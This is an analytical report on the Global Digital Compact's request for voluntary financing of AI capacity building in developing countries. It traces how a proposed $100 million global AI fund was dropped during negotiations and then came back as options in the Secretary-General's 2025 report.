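# The Global Digital Compact's request for voluntary financing of AI capacity building

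## What does the Compact ask for on financing AI capacity building?

In the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), member states of the United Nations (UN) ask the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" for artificial intelligence (AI) capacity building. The request is in paragraph 63, the last paragraph under the Compact's fifth and final objective, which concerns AI. The Compact is an agreement on digital cooperation and AI governance. Governments adopted it on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York, as an annex to a broader declaration called the Pact for the Future. The UN's official edition, *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), contains both texts.

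The Pact and its annexes make up resolution 79/1 of the UN General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to its record of *The Pact for the Future* (2024). However, more than ten states had formally objected to the Compact's text during the negotiations, and Russia submitted an amendment to the Pact as the summit opened, according to the German Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024).

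The Compact is a General Assembly resolution, so it is a recommendation to member states, not a treaty. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can bind states only on a few internal matters, above all the UN's budget and each member's share of it. The Compact is not ratified by parliaments or enforceable in court. In its closing part, states promise to implement it while "respecting national policies and priorities". The 2030 Agenda, the resolution that contains the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), has the same legal form, and *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, lists the Agenda among "non-binding commitments".

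Unlike the states, the Secretary-General has a duty under the Charter to perform the functions that the Assembly entrusts to the office. An Assembly "request" to the Secretary-General therefore works as an instruction.

### Why poorer countries seek outside money for AI

AI capacity building means helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data, models and institutions they need to use, develop and govern AI. Examples include training officials to write an AI law, building a shared computing centre, and creating a data set in a language that commercial developers have neglected.

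Computing power is the most visible shortage. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI reported that in 2024 none of the 100 largest computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country, and only one African country appeared in the top 300. It called this a rough proxy, since most such clusters lack the graphics processors that advanced AI needs. Developers without the capital to buy processors can rent computing from cloud companies, but they pay more. The Advisory Body knew of a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a three-month training run for a language model, and it judged that owning the processors would have cost many times less.

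Hardware is only part of the cost of a data centre, which also needs reliable electricity and internet connections, people who can run it, and data worth processing. It also helps if the government knows what it wants from AI, but in 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. These figures come from the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the Secretary-General's later reply to the financing request.

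Private investors are unlikely to close the gap by themselves. The Secretary-General wrote in that reply that, in the countries with the least AI, returns on capital adjusted for risk are often too low to attract enough private money. That leaves tax revenue, aid and philanthropy, and these countries tend to be short of tax revenue. The South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, argued more generally that carrying out the Compact requires greater global support for digital infrastructure, including financing and technology transfer, and that this applies equally to AI. Paragraph 63 covers financing but does not mention technology transfer.

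### The Advisory Body's proposal for a fund

Paragraph 63 names only one existing proposal, a global fund for AI. It came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), which the Secretary-General convened for twelve months from October 2023. The Advisory Body's 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, so their advice did not bind any government.

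The UN's press release on the Advisory Body's interim report, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (21 December 2023), does not mention a fund. It mentions seven functions for international AI governance, including support for collaboration on data, computing capacity and talent, but not how this would be paid for. The fund appears in the final report, as the fifth of seven recommendations. The Advisory Body released that report on 19 September 2024, three days before the Compact's adoption (Timcke (2024), *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's "Governing AI for Humanity"*). By then, states had already argued over a separate fund in earlier drafts of the Compact, which would have had the Secretary-General set one up with $100 million.

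The Advisory Body wanted the fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", the gap between countries that have the means to use and develop AI and countries that lack them. It thought it unrealistic to promise computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get, and proposed instead to secure a minimum for those who had no other way to get it. It also hoped that working together on capacity would build habits of cooperation between rival states and give countries with different rules a reason to develop common templates for governing data and models.

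The money would have gone first to shared computing, so that developers from countries without enough of their own could train and fine-tune models. The fund would also have paid for test environments and safety benchmarks, governance tools that any country could use, research on data relevant to the SDGs, and a public store of models and data sets. The Advisory Body thought a "relatively modest" fund could support small and medium-sized models, such as one for training farmers in their local language. Developers would share the machines by time slot and pay reasonable fees towards the running costs.

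Contributions could be in kind as well as in cash. A company might give processor time, a model, a curated data set or staff time, and the fund would pool these contributions and pass them on below market price. In-kind giving suits AI better than most development work because a few firms already hold much of what poorer countries lack, but it also gives those firms a say in what the countries receive. The Advisory Body saw a need for independent oversight and proposed a board drawn from governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies. The fund would also have scientific advice and its own capacity to monitor results. The Advisory Body based the operating model on other pooled efforts, including the European physics laboratory CERN, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

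The UN already has several funds, and the Advisory Body supported its case for a new one by comparing the money needed with the income of the Joint SDG Fund, a pooled fund through which donors support UN work on all the development goals. It put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, a range that it called indicative and that includes in-kind gifts from companies. It did not separate cash from in-kind gifts, so the cash needed could be considerably lower. The Joint SDG Fund took in about $57.7 million for all purposes in 2023, from around 16 donors. The bottom of the Advisory Body's range is about six times that amount.

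The Joint SDG Fund's rules were also a problem. It pays UN entities rather than funding national governments or communities directly, and it does not fund cross-border projects such as a regional computing centre. By the time of the report, its digital transformation stream, launched in 2023, had paid for one $250,000 project, with the money split equally between two UN agencies. Private companies had given the whole fund $83,155 since 2017, but nothing in 2023 or in the part of 2024 before the report was written. The Advisory Body also looked at the World Bank's Digital Development Partnership, to which it attributed $10.7 billion of investment in more than 80 countries by the end of 2022. That partnership focused on broadband, public digital systems and data. The Advisory Body concluded that no global fund had both the scale and the mandate for AI capacity building.

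### Paragraph 63, phrase by phrase

Paragraph 63 of the Compact has two sentences, which do not create a fund, set an amount or require any state to pay. ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, reproduces the paragraph on its page *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*.

In the first sentence, the states "emphasize the importance of increased investment, particularly from the private sector and philanthropy". This records a shared opinion but doesn't oblige anyone to invest, and it sets no target for measuring an increase. The word "particularly" leaves room for public money, but the states don't request any. The purpose, capacity building "for sustainable development", is broad, and neither sentence specifies which countries should benefit, although the neighbouring paragraphs mention developing countries.

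The website Bot Populi criticised the emphasis on private money in a draft of the Compact, objecting that it ignored what happened when governments relied on markets to spread internet access (Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact*). It cited 2023 industry research which found that mobile broadband had reached all but 5 per cent of the world, but that 38 per cent of the global population lived within range of a network and did not use it. The analogy is imperfect because markets did build most of the networks, but the Joint SDG Fund's $83,155 from companies and the Secretary-General's finding about low returns both support the objection. The objection is weaker against philanthropy, which does not need a return.

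The second sentence asks the Secretary-General alone to "develop" options for financing. A set of worked-out written proposals would satisfy this request. States chose stronger words elsewhere under the same objective, where they "commit to" establishing a scientific panel and starting a global dialogue on AI. A closer comparison is the Compact's request for a new UN office on digital technology. The Secretary-General must submit a proposal for establishing that office, with details of its functions, structure, location, resources and staffing. The Compact lists no such details for AI financing. The plural "options" implies that the Assembly is meant to choose among them, but the Secretary-General need not rank the options, cost them or recommend one.

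The Compact does not define "innovative". In development finance, the word usually means raising money outside ordinary aid budgets or spending future aid early. A well-known example is a charge on airline tickets that pays for health programmes. The Advisory Body's fund was largely a simple pool of government grants, and it is unclear whether such a pool would count as innovative.

"Voluntary" is the most restrictive word in the request. It rules out any compulsory levy on technology companies, as well as the UN's regular budget, which member states must fund through assessed shares and which the Assembly could in principle have used. Paragraph 63 would still allow donors to make binding commitments once they have agreed to give. The donor governments behind Gavi's vaccine bonds, for example, joined by choice and then made legally binding pledges of 10 to 20 years, as the United Nations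 report of 2025 describes.

The Compact asks for "financing" but does not define it. The Secretary-General's report, in a footnote, defines financing as loans, guarantees, equity (a share of ownership) and grants, and funding as only money that the recipient does not repay. On this reading, the Secretary-General could have answered the request with loans alone. The difference is considerable for a government already in debt, which would have to repay a loan for a computing centre even if the centre earned nothing.

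The Secretary-General must work "in consultation with potential contributors and the United Nations system", but neither group has a veto. The Compact doesn't define potential contributors, though governments, companies, foundations and development banks all plausibly qualify. The Secretary-General may also consult civil society and the countries that would receive the money, but the wording doesn't require it. For the new UN office, by contrast, the Compact requires consultations with member states, both rich and poor.

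The options must "take into account" the Advisory Body's recommendations "on a Global Fund on AI", so the Secretary-General has to address the fund. He could still comply by rejecting it with reasons or by proposing a different design that borrows some of its features. States thus kept the idea under consideration without endorsing it, three days after the final version of the recommendations was published.

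The options must also be "complementary to relevant United Nations funding mechanisms". The Compact does not list these mechanisms here, but its closing part gives the Digital Window of the Joint SDG Fund as an example of a UN channel for pooled investment. The new options should therefore complement a fund that the Advisory Body had just found too small and too narrow. The requirement to be complementary can be used to argue for or against a separate AI fund. A supporter can argue that such a fund would complement the existing ones by doing what they cannot. A donor wary of new institutions can answer that it would compete with them for contributions, and that enlarging the Digital Window would be enough.

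Finally, the Secretary-General must submit the options "for consideration by the General Assembly at the seventy-ninth session", which ran from September 2024 to September 2025. The deadline is firm for the Secretary-General, whose report is dated 2 July 2025. The Assembly's consideration can end in a decision, a request for more work, or no action. Even a fully designed fund would have needed a further decision to create it, and then donors willing to pay into it. The Compact sets no date for that decision, and its high-level review is not due until the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

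## How did a request to create a fund become a request for options?

The financing request began as an instruction to set up a fund. Two ambassadors to the UN, Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, chaired the Compact negotiations as co-facilitators and wrote each draft. They issued the first version, the zero draft, on 1 April 2024 and revised it four times (Rev.1 to Rev.4) before passing a final text to the President of the General Assembly in September. A global fund for AI appeared in the zero draft, Rev.1 and Rev.2, but not in Rev.3. The adopted text mentions the fund again, but only as an Advisory Body recommendation that the Secretary-General must take into account.

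The table compares the versions. The adopted wording probably dates from Rev.4, of 27 August.

| Version | Verb | What the Secretary-General would do | Sum | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April 2024 (paras 50–51) | request | establish a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development | "target amount" of $100 million at launch in 2025 | under his authority; voluntary contributions; progress reported in his annual report on the Compact |
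| Rev.1, 15 May (paras 60–61) | request | establish the same fund | "initial amount" of $100 million at launch in 2025 | as in the zero draft |
| Rev.2, 26 June (para 62) | request | establish a Global Fund for AI for Sustainable Development | none | consult potential contributors; report on progress within 12 months |
| Rev.3, 11 July (para 62) | invite | develop innovative financing options | none | for the Assembly's 79th session |
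| Adopted text, 22 September (para 63) | request | develop innovative voluntary financing options | none | consult potential contributors and the UN system; complement UN funding mechanisms; take into account the Advisory Body's recommendations on a fund; for the 79th session |

### A fund of $100 million

The zero draft proposed a fund with four purposes: developing data sets for public uses of AI, supporting computing capacity, training people in collaboration with technology companies and universities, and promoting uses of AI that serve the SDGs. The fund would have supported only enough computing capacity to apply existing AI models to local data, whereas the Advisory Body later wanted its fund to help developers train and fine-tune models as well.

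The $100 million was a target for the launch in 2025, and the fund would have relied on voluntary contributions from governments, companies and philanthropists. No earlier draft had made payment compulsory, so the word "voluntary" in the adopted text was not a retreat. The fund, the amount and the starting date disappeared from the text between April and July. The amount was well above the Joint SDG Fund's total income for 2023, but no donor had promised any of it, and the Secretary-General was to start consulting potential donors only after states had adopted the Compact.

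Rev.1 changed the "target amount" to an "initial amount", which suggests that more money would follow. But the draft was weaker on finance elsewhere. The co-facilitators cut the zero draft's reference to a "UN Digital Cooperation Fund" as one of the channels for financing the whole Compact, and its call for governments to use benchmarking when they included digital projects in their development aid.

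Rev.2 still contained a request to establish the fund, but without the sum, the launch date, the list of purposes or the phrase that placed the fund under the Secretary-General's authority. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024), a comparison of the drafts, describes the new language on the fund as "lighter". Rev.2 was stricter on timing, because it would have required the Secretary-General to report on the fund's progress within 12 months, while Rev.1 had left this to an annual report starting in 2026. Without a minimum sum, however, even a very small fund would have met the request.

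### Who supported the fund and who doubted it

Governments' first reactions were cautious. When they discussed the zero draft before its first reading on 12 April, they were interested in the fund but wanted to know more about its added value and funding implications, according to Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact*. There was also a preference for strengthening existing multilateral mechanisms.

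The European Union made the clearest objection on record. In a statement published on 1 July 2024, the EU (2024) said that it "still" did not understand the added value of the AI fund and that the fund would divert scarce money from existing instruments. The EU may have written the statement some weeks earlier, since the text refers to the proposed scientific panel on "AI and emerging technologies", a name that the co-facilitators used in Rev.1 and had shortened by Rev.2.

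The worry about diversion applies to some extent even to a voluntary fund, because a donor government with a fixed aid budget usually gives less to something else when it gives to something new. The worry applies less to companies, which had given the Joint SDG Fund almost nothing and so had little to divert from it.

Some developing countries kept pressing for a fund. Alison Gillwald, who directs the think tank Research ICT Africa, told the South African news site TechCentral after the compact's adoption that countries including South Africa had held out for a "solidarity fund" for AI development. The Group of 77 (G77), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, negotiated jointly with China. In its statement on the zero draft, the G77 welcomed the "measurable commitments and concrete deliverables" and asked for more time before the first reading. Its praise was for the draft as a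 whole, which included a fund with a sum and a launch date. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (Surasky, 2024), an analysis written during the talks, reported clashes inside the G77 and China as well as between the United States, China and the EU.

The South Centre's *Global Digital Compact Charting a New Era in Digital Governance* (2025) gives the broadest account of the two sides. Developed countries strongly resisted new mechanisms, including those the Advisory Body recommended, that might duplicate existing ones within the UN. Developing countries wanted digital governance centred on the UN. Financing remained a key issue throughout the talks, which reopened older North–South disputes, including one over preferential access to finance for developing countries.

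This suggests that other rich countries probably shared the EU's doubts about the fund, but the South Centre does not name them, and Surasky does not record the United States' view. The disagreement was much more about the institution and who would pay than about AI capacity building itself. On 1 July, between Rev.2 and Rev.3, the General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building.

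### July: the fund disappears

The co-facilitators removed the fund from the draft between 26 June and 11 July. In the UN's *GDC Rev 3* (2024), states would only have invited the Secretary-General "to develop innovative financing options" for the Assembly to consider. Surasky called this a "timid invitation". In Rev.2, states had encouraged "public and private investment" in AI capacity building, but in Rev.3 they encouraged investment "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy".

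No public source attributes the removal to a particular state. The EU had argued against the fund, but that does not show that it caused the deletion. The co-facilitators may have concluded from several delegations' comments that the fund would not win agreement. They hoped to produce a text that every government could accept without further talks, and they softened much else in it. Rev.2 had set targets of basic digital skills for at least 80 per cent of people and basic broadband priced at less than 2 per cent of the average income of the poorest 40 per cent. Rev.3 turned both into general aims without numbers.

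Some figures were removed from the text, but Rev.3 still included the aim of increasing financing for data on sustainable development by 50 per cent. That aim did not require a new institution or specify who would pay, which may have made it easier to accept than a fund.

The co-facilitators put Rev.3 to states under a silence procedure. A draft counts as agreed under this procedure unless a state objects before a deadline, and objecting is called breaking silence. As DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024) explains, the UN adopted the method during the pandemic to speed up the approval of documents, and only the passages to which someone objects reopen for negotiation. (DNSRF is the DNS Research Federation, a group that studies internet policy.)

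The silence procedure began on 12 July, according to ICANN (2024), the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. Surasky reports that the EU, the G77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand, Australia and others had all broken silence by the deadline of 16 July. Both rich and poor countries had therefore objected to Rev.3, so we can't tell from their objections which side was unhappy about the fund. Surasky learned indirectly that the most substantial complaints concerned internet governance (paragraphs 26 to 28), AI governance (49 to 56) and the follow-up to the Compact (63 to 72). The financing request was in paragraph 62, just outside the last of these ranges. It still changed before the adoption, so either at least one government must have raised it or the co-facilitators must have reopened it themselves. It is not clear which.

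By then the talks were hard to follow from outside. The UN did not publish Rev.3; it became public through a leak. DNSRF reports that the organisers consulted companies, civil society and technical experts in May and then not again until 22 August, when speakers had two minutes each. The sum and then the fund disappeared from the drafts during that gap, so outside groups that supported the fund had no formal chance to defend it.

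### August: the fund returns as a reference

The adopted paragraph changes the invitation back to a request, with the conditions in the last row of the table. These include the reference to a "Global Fund on AI", which UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, highlighted in a presentation on the Compact.

This looks like a compromise, though no delegation has publicly described one. Supporters of a fund got a reporting requirement and a mention of their idea, while sceptics got assurances that nobody would have to pay and that the result would not duplicate what already existed. The requirement to complement existing mechanisms comes close to addressing the EU's complaint about diverted money.

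The new wording almost certainly appeared in Rev.4, the draft of 27 August. The evidence is indirect and comes from a public ICANN mailing list where officials and internet policy specialists exchanged drafts. On 10 September, Fiona Alexander circulated the 6 September version, which the co-facilitators had sent to the President of the General Assembly. In the discussion that followed (Alexander (2024), in *Latest on GDC*), Justin Fair of the US State Department wrote that the co-facilitators had changed only two paragraphs since Rev.4 and that most delegations opposed reopening the draft. Jordan Carter, who had seen a comparison of the texts, said the main changes were weaker language on internet shutdowns in paragraph 29 and one substituted word in paragraph 31, neither of which concerns financing. If no one altered the financing paragraph between 6 and 22 September, the adopted wording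 was already in Rev.4.

Rev.4 went out under a second silence procedure, with a deadline of 15:00 New York time on 29 August, one day after the text reached the mailing list (Alexander, 2024). In that mailing-list thread, Israel Rosas of the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, wrote that "kicking the can down the road" seemed the best compromise for now on the contentious topics. He was referring to the whole draft, but his description fits the financing paragraph well.

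Russia and several G77 members, including India, Eritrea and Iran, broke silence again. They mainly criticised the references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns, according to *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024), a monthly review from DENIC, the German domain registry. The version of 6 September changed the shutdown language, which matches that complaint. The co-facilitators made no further change on financing, so any remaining objections to that paragraph were evidently too weak to reopen it. At the summit, Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact, co-sponsored by Belarus and North Korea, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation reports. The financing request passed as drafted.

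If this dating is right, negotiators settled the reference to the Advisory Body's recommendations about three weeks before the Advisory Body published them on 19 September. The original timetable helps explain this order. In a project document, the UN (2023) had planned the final report for July 2024, which would have let governments read it before Rev.4. The reference stayed in the Compact even though the report came late.

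It is unclear how much delegates knew about the recommendations in August. The South Centre says developed countries resisted the Advisory Body's proposals during the talks, which suggests that delegates knew the outline. But it published that account in 2025 and may have used the finished report to describe an earlier, vaguer dispute.

The idea of a fund had been in the Compact's drafts since April, more than five months before the Advisory Body's final report. The final reference therefore brought back a proposal that states had already discussed, now backed by independent experts. It also referred to a larger sum, since even the low end of the Advisory Body's yearly range, including gifts in kind, is three and a half times the one-off launch sum in the zero draft. Delegates who had not seen the report in advance could not have known this when they settled the wording.

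### The argument over private and voluntary money

Civil society critics objected to the kind of money that the Compact favoured. Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook*, written when Rev.4 was current, grouped the AI paragraph with the plans to extend internet access through blended finance, which would use public money to attract private investors, and with the partnerships between governments and companies for digital infrastructure. It argued that all of these repeated an earlier mistake of relying on markets.

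The successive drafts partly support this criticism. The first three versions explicitly mentioned public investment alongside private investment, but Rev.3 did not. However, none of those versions set a target for how much governments should contribute to AI capacity building. Under the zero draft, companies and foundations could have supplied the entire $100 million, so restoring the original fund would not by itself have secured public finance. The zero draft's benchmarks for digital aid came closer to securing it, but they covered digital projects in general and had been removed by May.

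The Advisory Body shared some of the critics' concern. It wrote in its final report, quoted in GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*, that the stakes were too high "to rely only on market forces" and a patchwork of national and multilateral action. The Secretary-General therefore had to develop options from a paragraph that favoured private and philanthropic money, while considering advice from a body that thought markets alone were not enough.

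The main argument for voluntary and mixed finance is that public money is short. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *A new era in digital governance* argued that funding the Compact at the necessary scale would require private, public and multilateral contributors. It considered blended instruments that include companies and philanthropies especially important because international finances were tight. This is a good reason for governments to look beyond their aid budgets, but companies and foundations may not fill the gap, since nothing in the Compact obliges them to.

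## What options did the Secretary-General propose?

Secretary-General António Guterres responded to the financing request in a 20-page report, document A/79/966, dated 2 July 2025. He proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, a platform for funders to coordinate their spending, and a mechanism for matching in-kind donations with countries that could use them. The fund, his main option, revived a proposal that the co-facilitators had dropped from the Compact a year earlier. Its initial size would be at least ten times the $100 million proposed in the first draft.

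Guterres writes in the United Nations report that he developed the options in consultation with potential contributors and the UN system, but he does not name the contributors or describe what they wanted. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *Publications* lists five reference documents to the report. One is an overview of the consultations, and the others cover pathways for building AI capacity, the UN's existing work, financing announcements from 2020 to 2025, and case studies of financing mechanisms.

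### Who needs the money

Guterres sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity", because the kind of money a country can attract depends on how prepared it is.

| Tier | Typical situation | What the next step requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | no strategy, or no plan for carrying it out; unreliable power and internet; few data sets or specialists | the minimum AI capacity; a national AI centre |
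| 1: AI experimenters | basic computing in universities or government; pilots in health, education or farming | more computing; proven uses in priority sectors |
| 2: AI ready | a national data centre or mid-sized computing cluster; some start-ups | larger infrastructure; capital for growing companies |
| 3: AI-enabled | wide use of AI in business and public services; stable energy and internet | capacity to train large models; frontier research |
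| 4: AI developers | home-grown foundation models (large general-purpose models) | none |

These descriptions include no numerical thresholds, and Guterres does not say which countries belong in each tier. The fund would start with tier 0, so a government near the boundary would have a reason to understate how prepared its country is.

To leave tier 0, a country needs the minimum AI capacity: basic skills, computing, data and models, plus a national AI strategy and international collaboration. With these, a ministry could test an AI tool on a local problem, officials could write better-informed rules, and the country could take a real part in talks on AI standards. Developers would use a little local computing and rented cloud services to adapt existing models instead of building their own. Guterres expects the minimum to be of similar scale in every country at first. That seems plausible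 for a national AI centre but less so for training, which costs more in a country with more people to train.

Guterres does not estimate what the minimum would cost per country, but he counts 92 vulnerable states (least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island developing states). Dividing the fund's $1 billion to $3 billion equally among them would give each about $11 million to $33 million. Even $33 million is less than half of what one company spent on a single training run in the Advisory Body's example. The fund would probably give more to fewer countries, since Guterres writes of a "cohort" of unspecified size.

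Much larger sums had already been announced by mid-2025. A summit in Kigali had resolved to set up a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa, and the European Union had launched €200 billion of investment in AI. Guterres cautioned that several announcements identified no clear source of money and that many of the existing funds served one country or part of a region. He found that even if the African fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, including ten of the least developed countries, might receive nothing from any announced fund.

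### A temporary fund

The Global Fund for AI would pool voluntary contributions, mainly from governments and philanthropists, and pay for projects in tier 0 countries and some in tier 1. An administrative agent would run it, and a steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipients' representatives and others would guide its decisions. Independent panels would assess investments on technical grounds, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say. Guterres wants contributions and decisions to be public, but he proposes to report spending only in aggregate, which would make it harder for outsiders to trace money to particular projects.

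The first group of countries would move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years, and the fund could close once it had met its goals. Spread over those two to four years, the initial commitment would be $250 million to $1.5 billion a year. This range overlaps with the Advisory Body's yearly estimate, but that estimate included gifts in kind, which Guterres handles separately, so his fund would probably need more cash.

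A fund that closes may appeal to donors who are wary of permanent institutions, but computing centres will still need electricity, staff and new processors after it closes. Guterres argues that tier 1 countries would find it easier to get development loans. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) recommends a different design, based on a comparison of nine international funds, including Gavi and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Donors would replenish the fund every three to five years, the fund would hold reserves for 12 months of spending, and no contributor would have more than 20 per cent of the votes. Guterres leaves voting shares open. Velasco and colleagues treat their principles as hypotheses because the funds they compared worked in other fields.

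### Ways of raising the money

The most novel source would be a consortium of large technology platforms, whose members would donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of "relevant technology transactions", or one to five cents on a $100 purchase. Raising $1 billion would take $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $2 trillion at the higher one. Raising $3 billion would take $30 trillion or $6 trillion.

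Guterres neither defines these transactions nor estimates their volume, and the amount raised would depend almost entirely on the definition. A payment platform handles far more money than it earns, so counting every payment would produce a much larger base than counting only the companies' own sales. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he called $3 billion less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which implies revenue of more than $300 billion. If revenue were the base, a company with exactly $300 billion would give $30 million a year at 0.01 per cent and $150 million at 0.05 per cent. Raising $1 billion in a year would take 34 such companies at the lower rate and seven at the higher one.

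Guterres's main precedent is Unitaid, a global health agency that receives money from a charge on airline tickets. He says the charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006. Governments chose whether to introduce it, but passengers had to pay it. France, the largest contributor, levies it as a tax that airlines collect with the fare. His other precedent, universal service funds, usually depends on compulsory payments by telecommunications companies. He acknowledges the difference, describing the technology contribution as "donation-based rather than taxation-based". The precedents show that small charges on many transactions can add up, but not that companies will pay them by choice. The airline charge has raised about $130 million a year, and at that rate raising $1 billion would take nearly eight years.

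A company that donates bears a cost that its competitors can avoid, and it can stop donating in a bad year. A consortium would reduce the competitive disadvantage if most large platforms joined.

The second source is similar. Exchanges for digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, or services that run on blockchains (shared digital ledgers), would donate a small part of each transaction. Guterres argues that this suits AI because many blockchain operations also use a lot of computing. He suggests no rate and says the fund would need safeguards on financial management and transparency. Income would presumably rise and fall with trading, which would make it a poor basis for multi-year grants.

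AI development bonds would make future aid available sooner. Their model is the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, which issues Gavi's vaccine bonds. The World Bank, as the facility's treasury manager, turns donor governments' long-term pledges into bonds. Gavi receives the proceeds from investors at once, and the donors repay the investors over the following years. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the facility's first five years.

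For AI, the bond proceeds could go to the Global Fund for AI or to a separate body. The recipient country would not have to repay the bondholders, so even a project that earned nothing could attract private capital. But donors would eventually supply all the money, plus interest. Guterres's suggested uses include data centres, but processors become outdated within a few years, so donors could still be paying for equipment long after a centre had replaced it. Bonds make more sense for buildings, power supplies or an early burst of training, whose benefits last longer.

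Guterres also wants the fund to work with multilateral development banks, which lend to governments. For example, the fund's grant might pay for staff and training while a bank's loan paid for a data centre. Each dollar in the fund would then support a larger project, but the country would have to repay the loan. NextBillion's *Financing AI Transformation in LMICs* finds that the banks tend to spread the parts of an AI programme across separate projects, teams and financing instruments. A joint project with the fund would not fix this problem unless the bank ran the parts together.

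### Ways of spending it

The fund would release money for some grants only as countries reached agreed milestones. This follows the practice of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. There, national committees design the programmes, outside experts review the proposals, and an independent inspector general oversees the spending. Guterres would adapt most of this model, replacing health targets with milestones for AI capacity.

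Performance payments reward results, which a tier 0 country can't show until it has spent money. Velasco and colleagues think that performance-linked finance becomes viable at a second stage, when projects have clearer milestones, and that countries laying foundations need patient public money. Their procedure provides an initial round of funding, usually for 12 months, and ties later payments to progress. Guterres also includes traditional grants among his options because they let tier 0 countries plan ahead.

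Debt swaps could work without the fund. A creditor government would cancel part of what a country owes, and the country would invest an equivalent amount in AI infrastructure, skills or institutions. Guterres writes that this would provide "immediate fiscal relief", but the relief is limited because the debtor government has to spend what it saves. It gains most if it had already planned the AI spending, or if it can replace foreign-currency payments with domestic spending.

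Recent swaps often work differently. According to GlobalCapital's *Nine countries in pipeline for debt-for-development swaps*, Côte d'Ivoire used a €240 million World Bank guarantee to get a cheaper 15-year loan of €400 million, which it used to buy back about €370 million of expensive commercial debt. This gave the government access to about €330 million over five years to build more than 30 schools. The gain came from lower interest and later repayment. No creditor forgave any debt, and the new loan was slightly larger than the debt it replaced.

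The guarantee made the new loan possible, and the International Rescue Committee's *Rethinking Debt Swaps in Fragile Contexts* (2026) identifies providing guarantees as one of the central challenges in such deals. It also reports that debt-for-nature swaps have raised just over $3 billion since the 1980s, about the same as the upper end of Guterres's initial target. The World Bank advises checking whether each swap leaves the debtor with a net financial gain, how it affects the country's ability to sustain its debt, and what else the money could have done. On the last point, a swap for AI would have to compare well with spending on schools and clinics.

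Blended finance would use grants to cover part of investors' losses if local AI companies failed, so that private investors would put in money too. In another version, a multilateral body would bundle sound loans that local banks had made to AI projects into securities and sell them to investors. The banks would recover their cash early and, in return, promise to make more such loans. Both versions need companies that earn enough to repay lenders or investors, and Guterres accepts that they will probably become viable only after a country has the minimum AI capacity. They are therefore of little use to the countries that the fund is meant to serve first.

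### Coordination and gifts in kind

Donors could use the coordination platform to meet every quarter, share their plans, agree on common measures of success and look for projects to finance together. The platform would not finance anything itself. Guterres expects money for AI capacity building to keep flowing outside the fund, and he wants to avoid the fragmentation that has troubled climate finance. Donors would keep full control of their own money, which makes the platform cheap and easy to join, but nobody on it could require a donor to support one of the 48 states that other funds might miss.

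Through the matching mechanism, companies would offer computing credits, training or other services at cost or below market rates, and countries would request what suited their national strategies. The companies would get access to new markets and skilled people in return, a commercial incentive that pure donations lack. But a country may become dependent on a supplier whose discount later ends. T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low and Middle Income Countries* (2025), a brief by Danil Kerimi for the G20's network of think tanks, warns that if countries spend all their cash funding on services from the largest cloud companies, little will be left to develop local AI businesses and public projects.

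Guterres's evidence for non-financial help is uneven. He reports that over 87 per cent of graduates of a German training programme for officials "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". One official rarely implements a national strategy, and governments that send officials for training may already have been planning a strategy. Without a comparison group, the figure is weak evidence of the training's effect.

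### How well the proposals meet the request

Guterres met the deadline, and the United Nations' tracking page for the request, *Objective 5.9*, marks the submission as completed. He also met the condition that financing be voluntary, since none of his options would compel a government or company to join.

His proposals fit the word "innovative" less well. Ordinary contributions from governments and philanthropists would be the fund's "backbone", and he says development banks and others already use several of the tools. This may be sensible for countries with few alternatives, but it doesn't resolve the EU's earlier objection, because most of the money would still come from the same aid budgets. Only the company donations would clearly be new money, and they are the least tested part of the proposals.

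Guterres adopted the purpose and much of the form of the fund the Advisory Body had proposed, which went further than he had to. He did less to show that the fund would complement existing UN mechanisms. He repeated the Advisory Body's criticisms of the Joint SDG Fund and wrote that a new fund would complement it, but did not explain how the two would divide the work or avoid competing for donors. The new fund seems to overlap less with another UN pooled fund, the Digital Cooperation Fund, because the AI window described in that fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) concerns AI governance.

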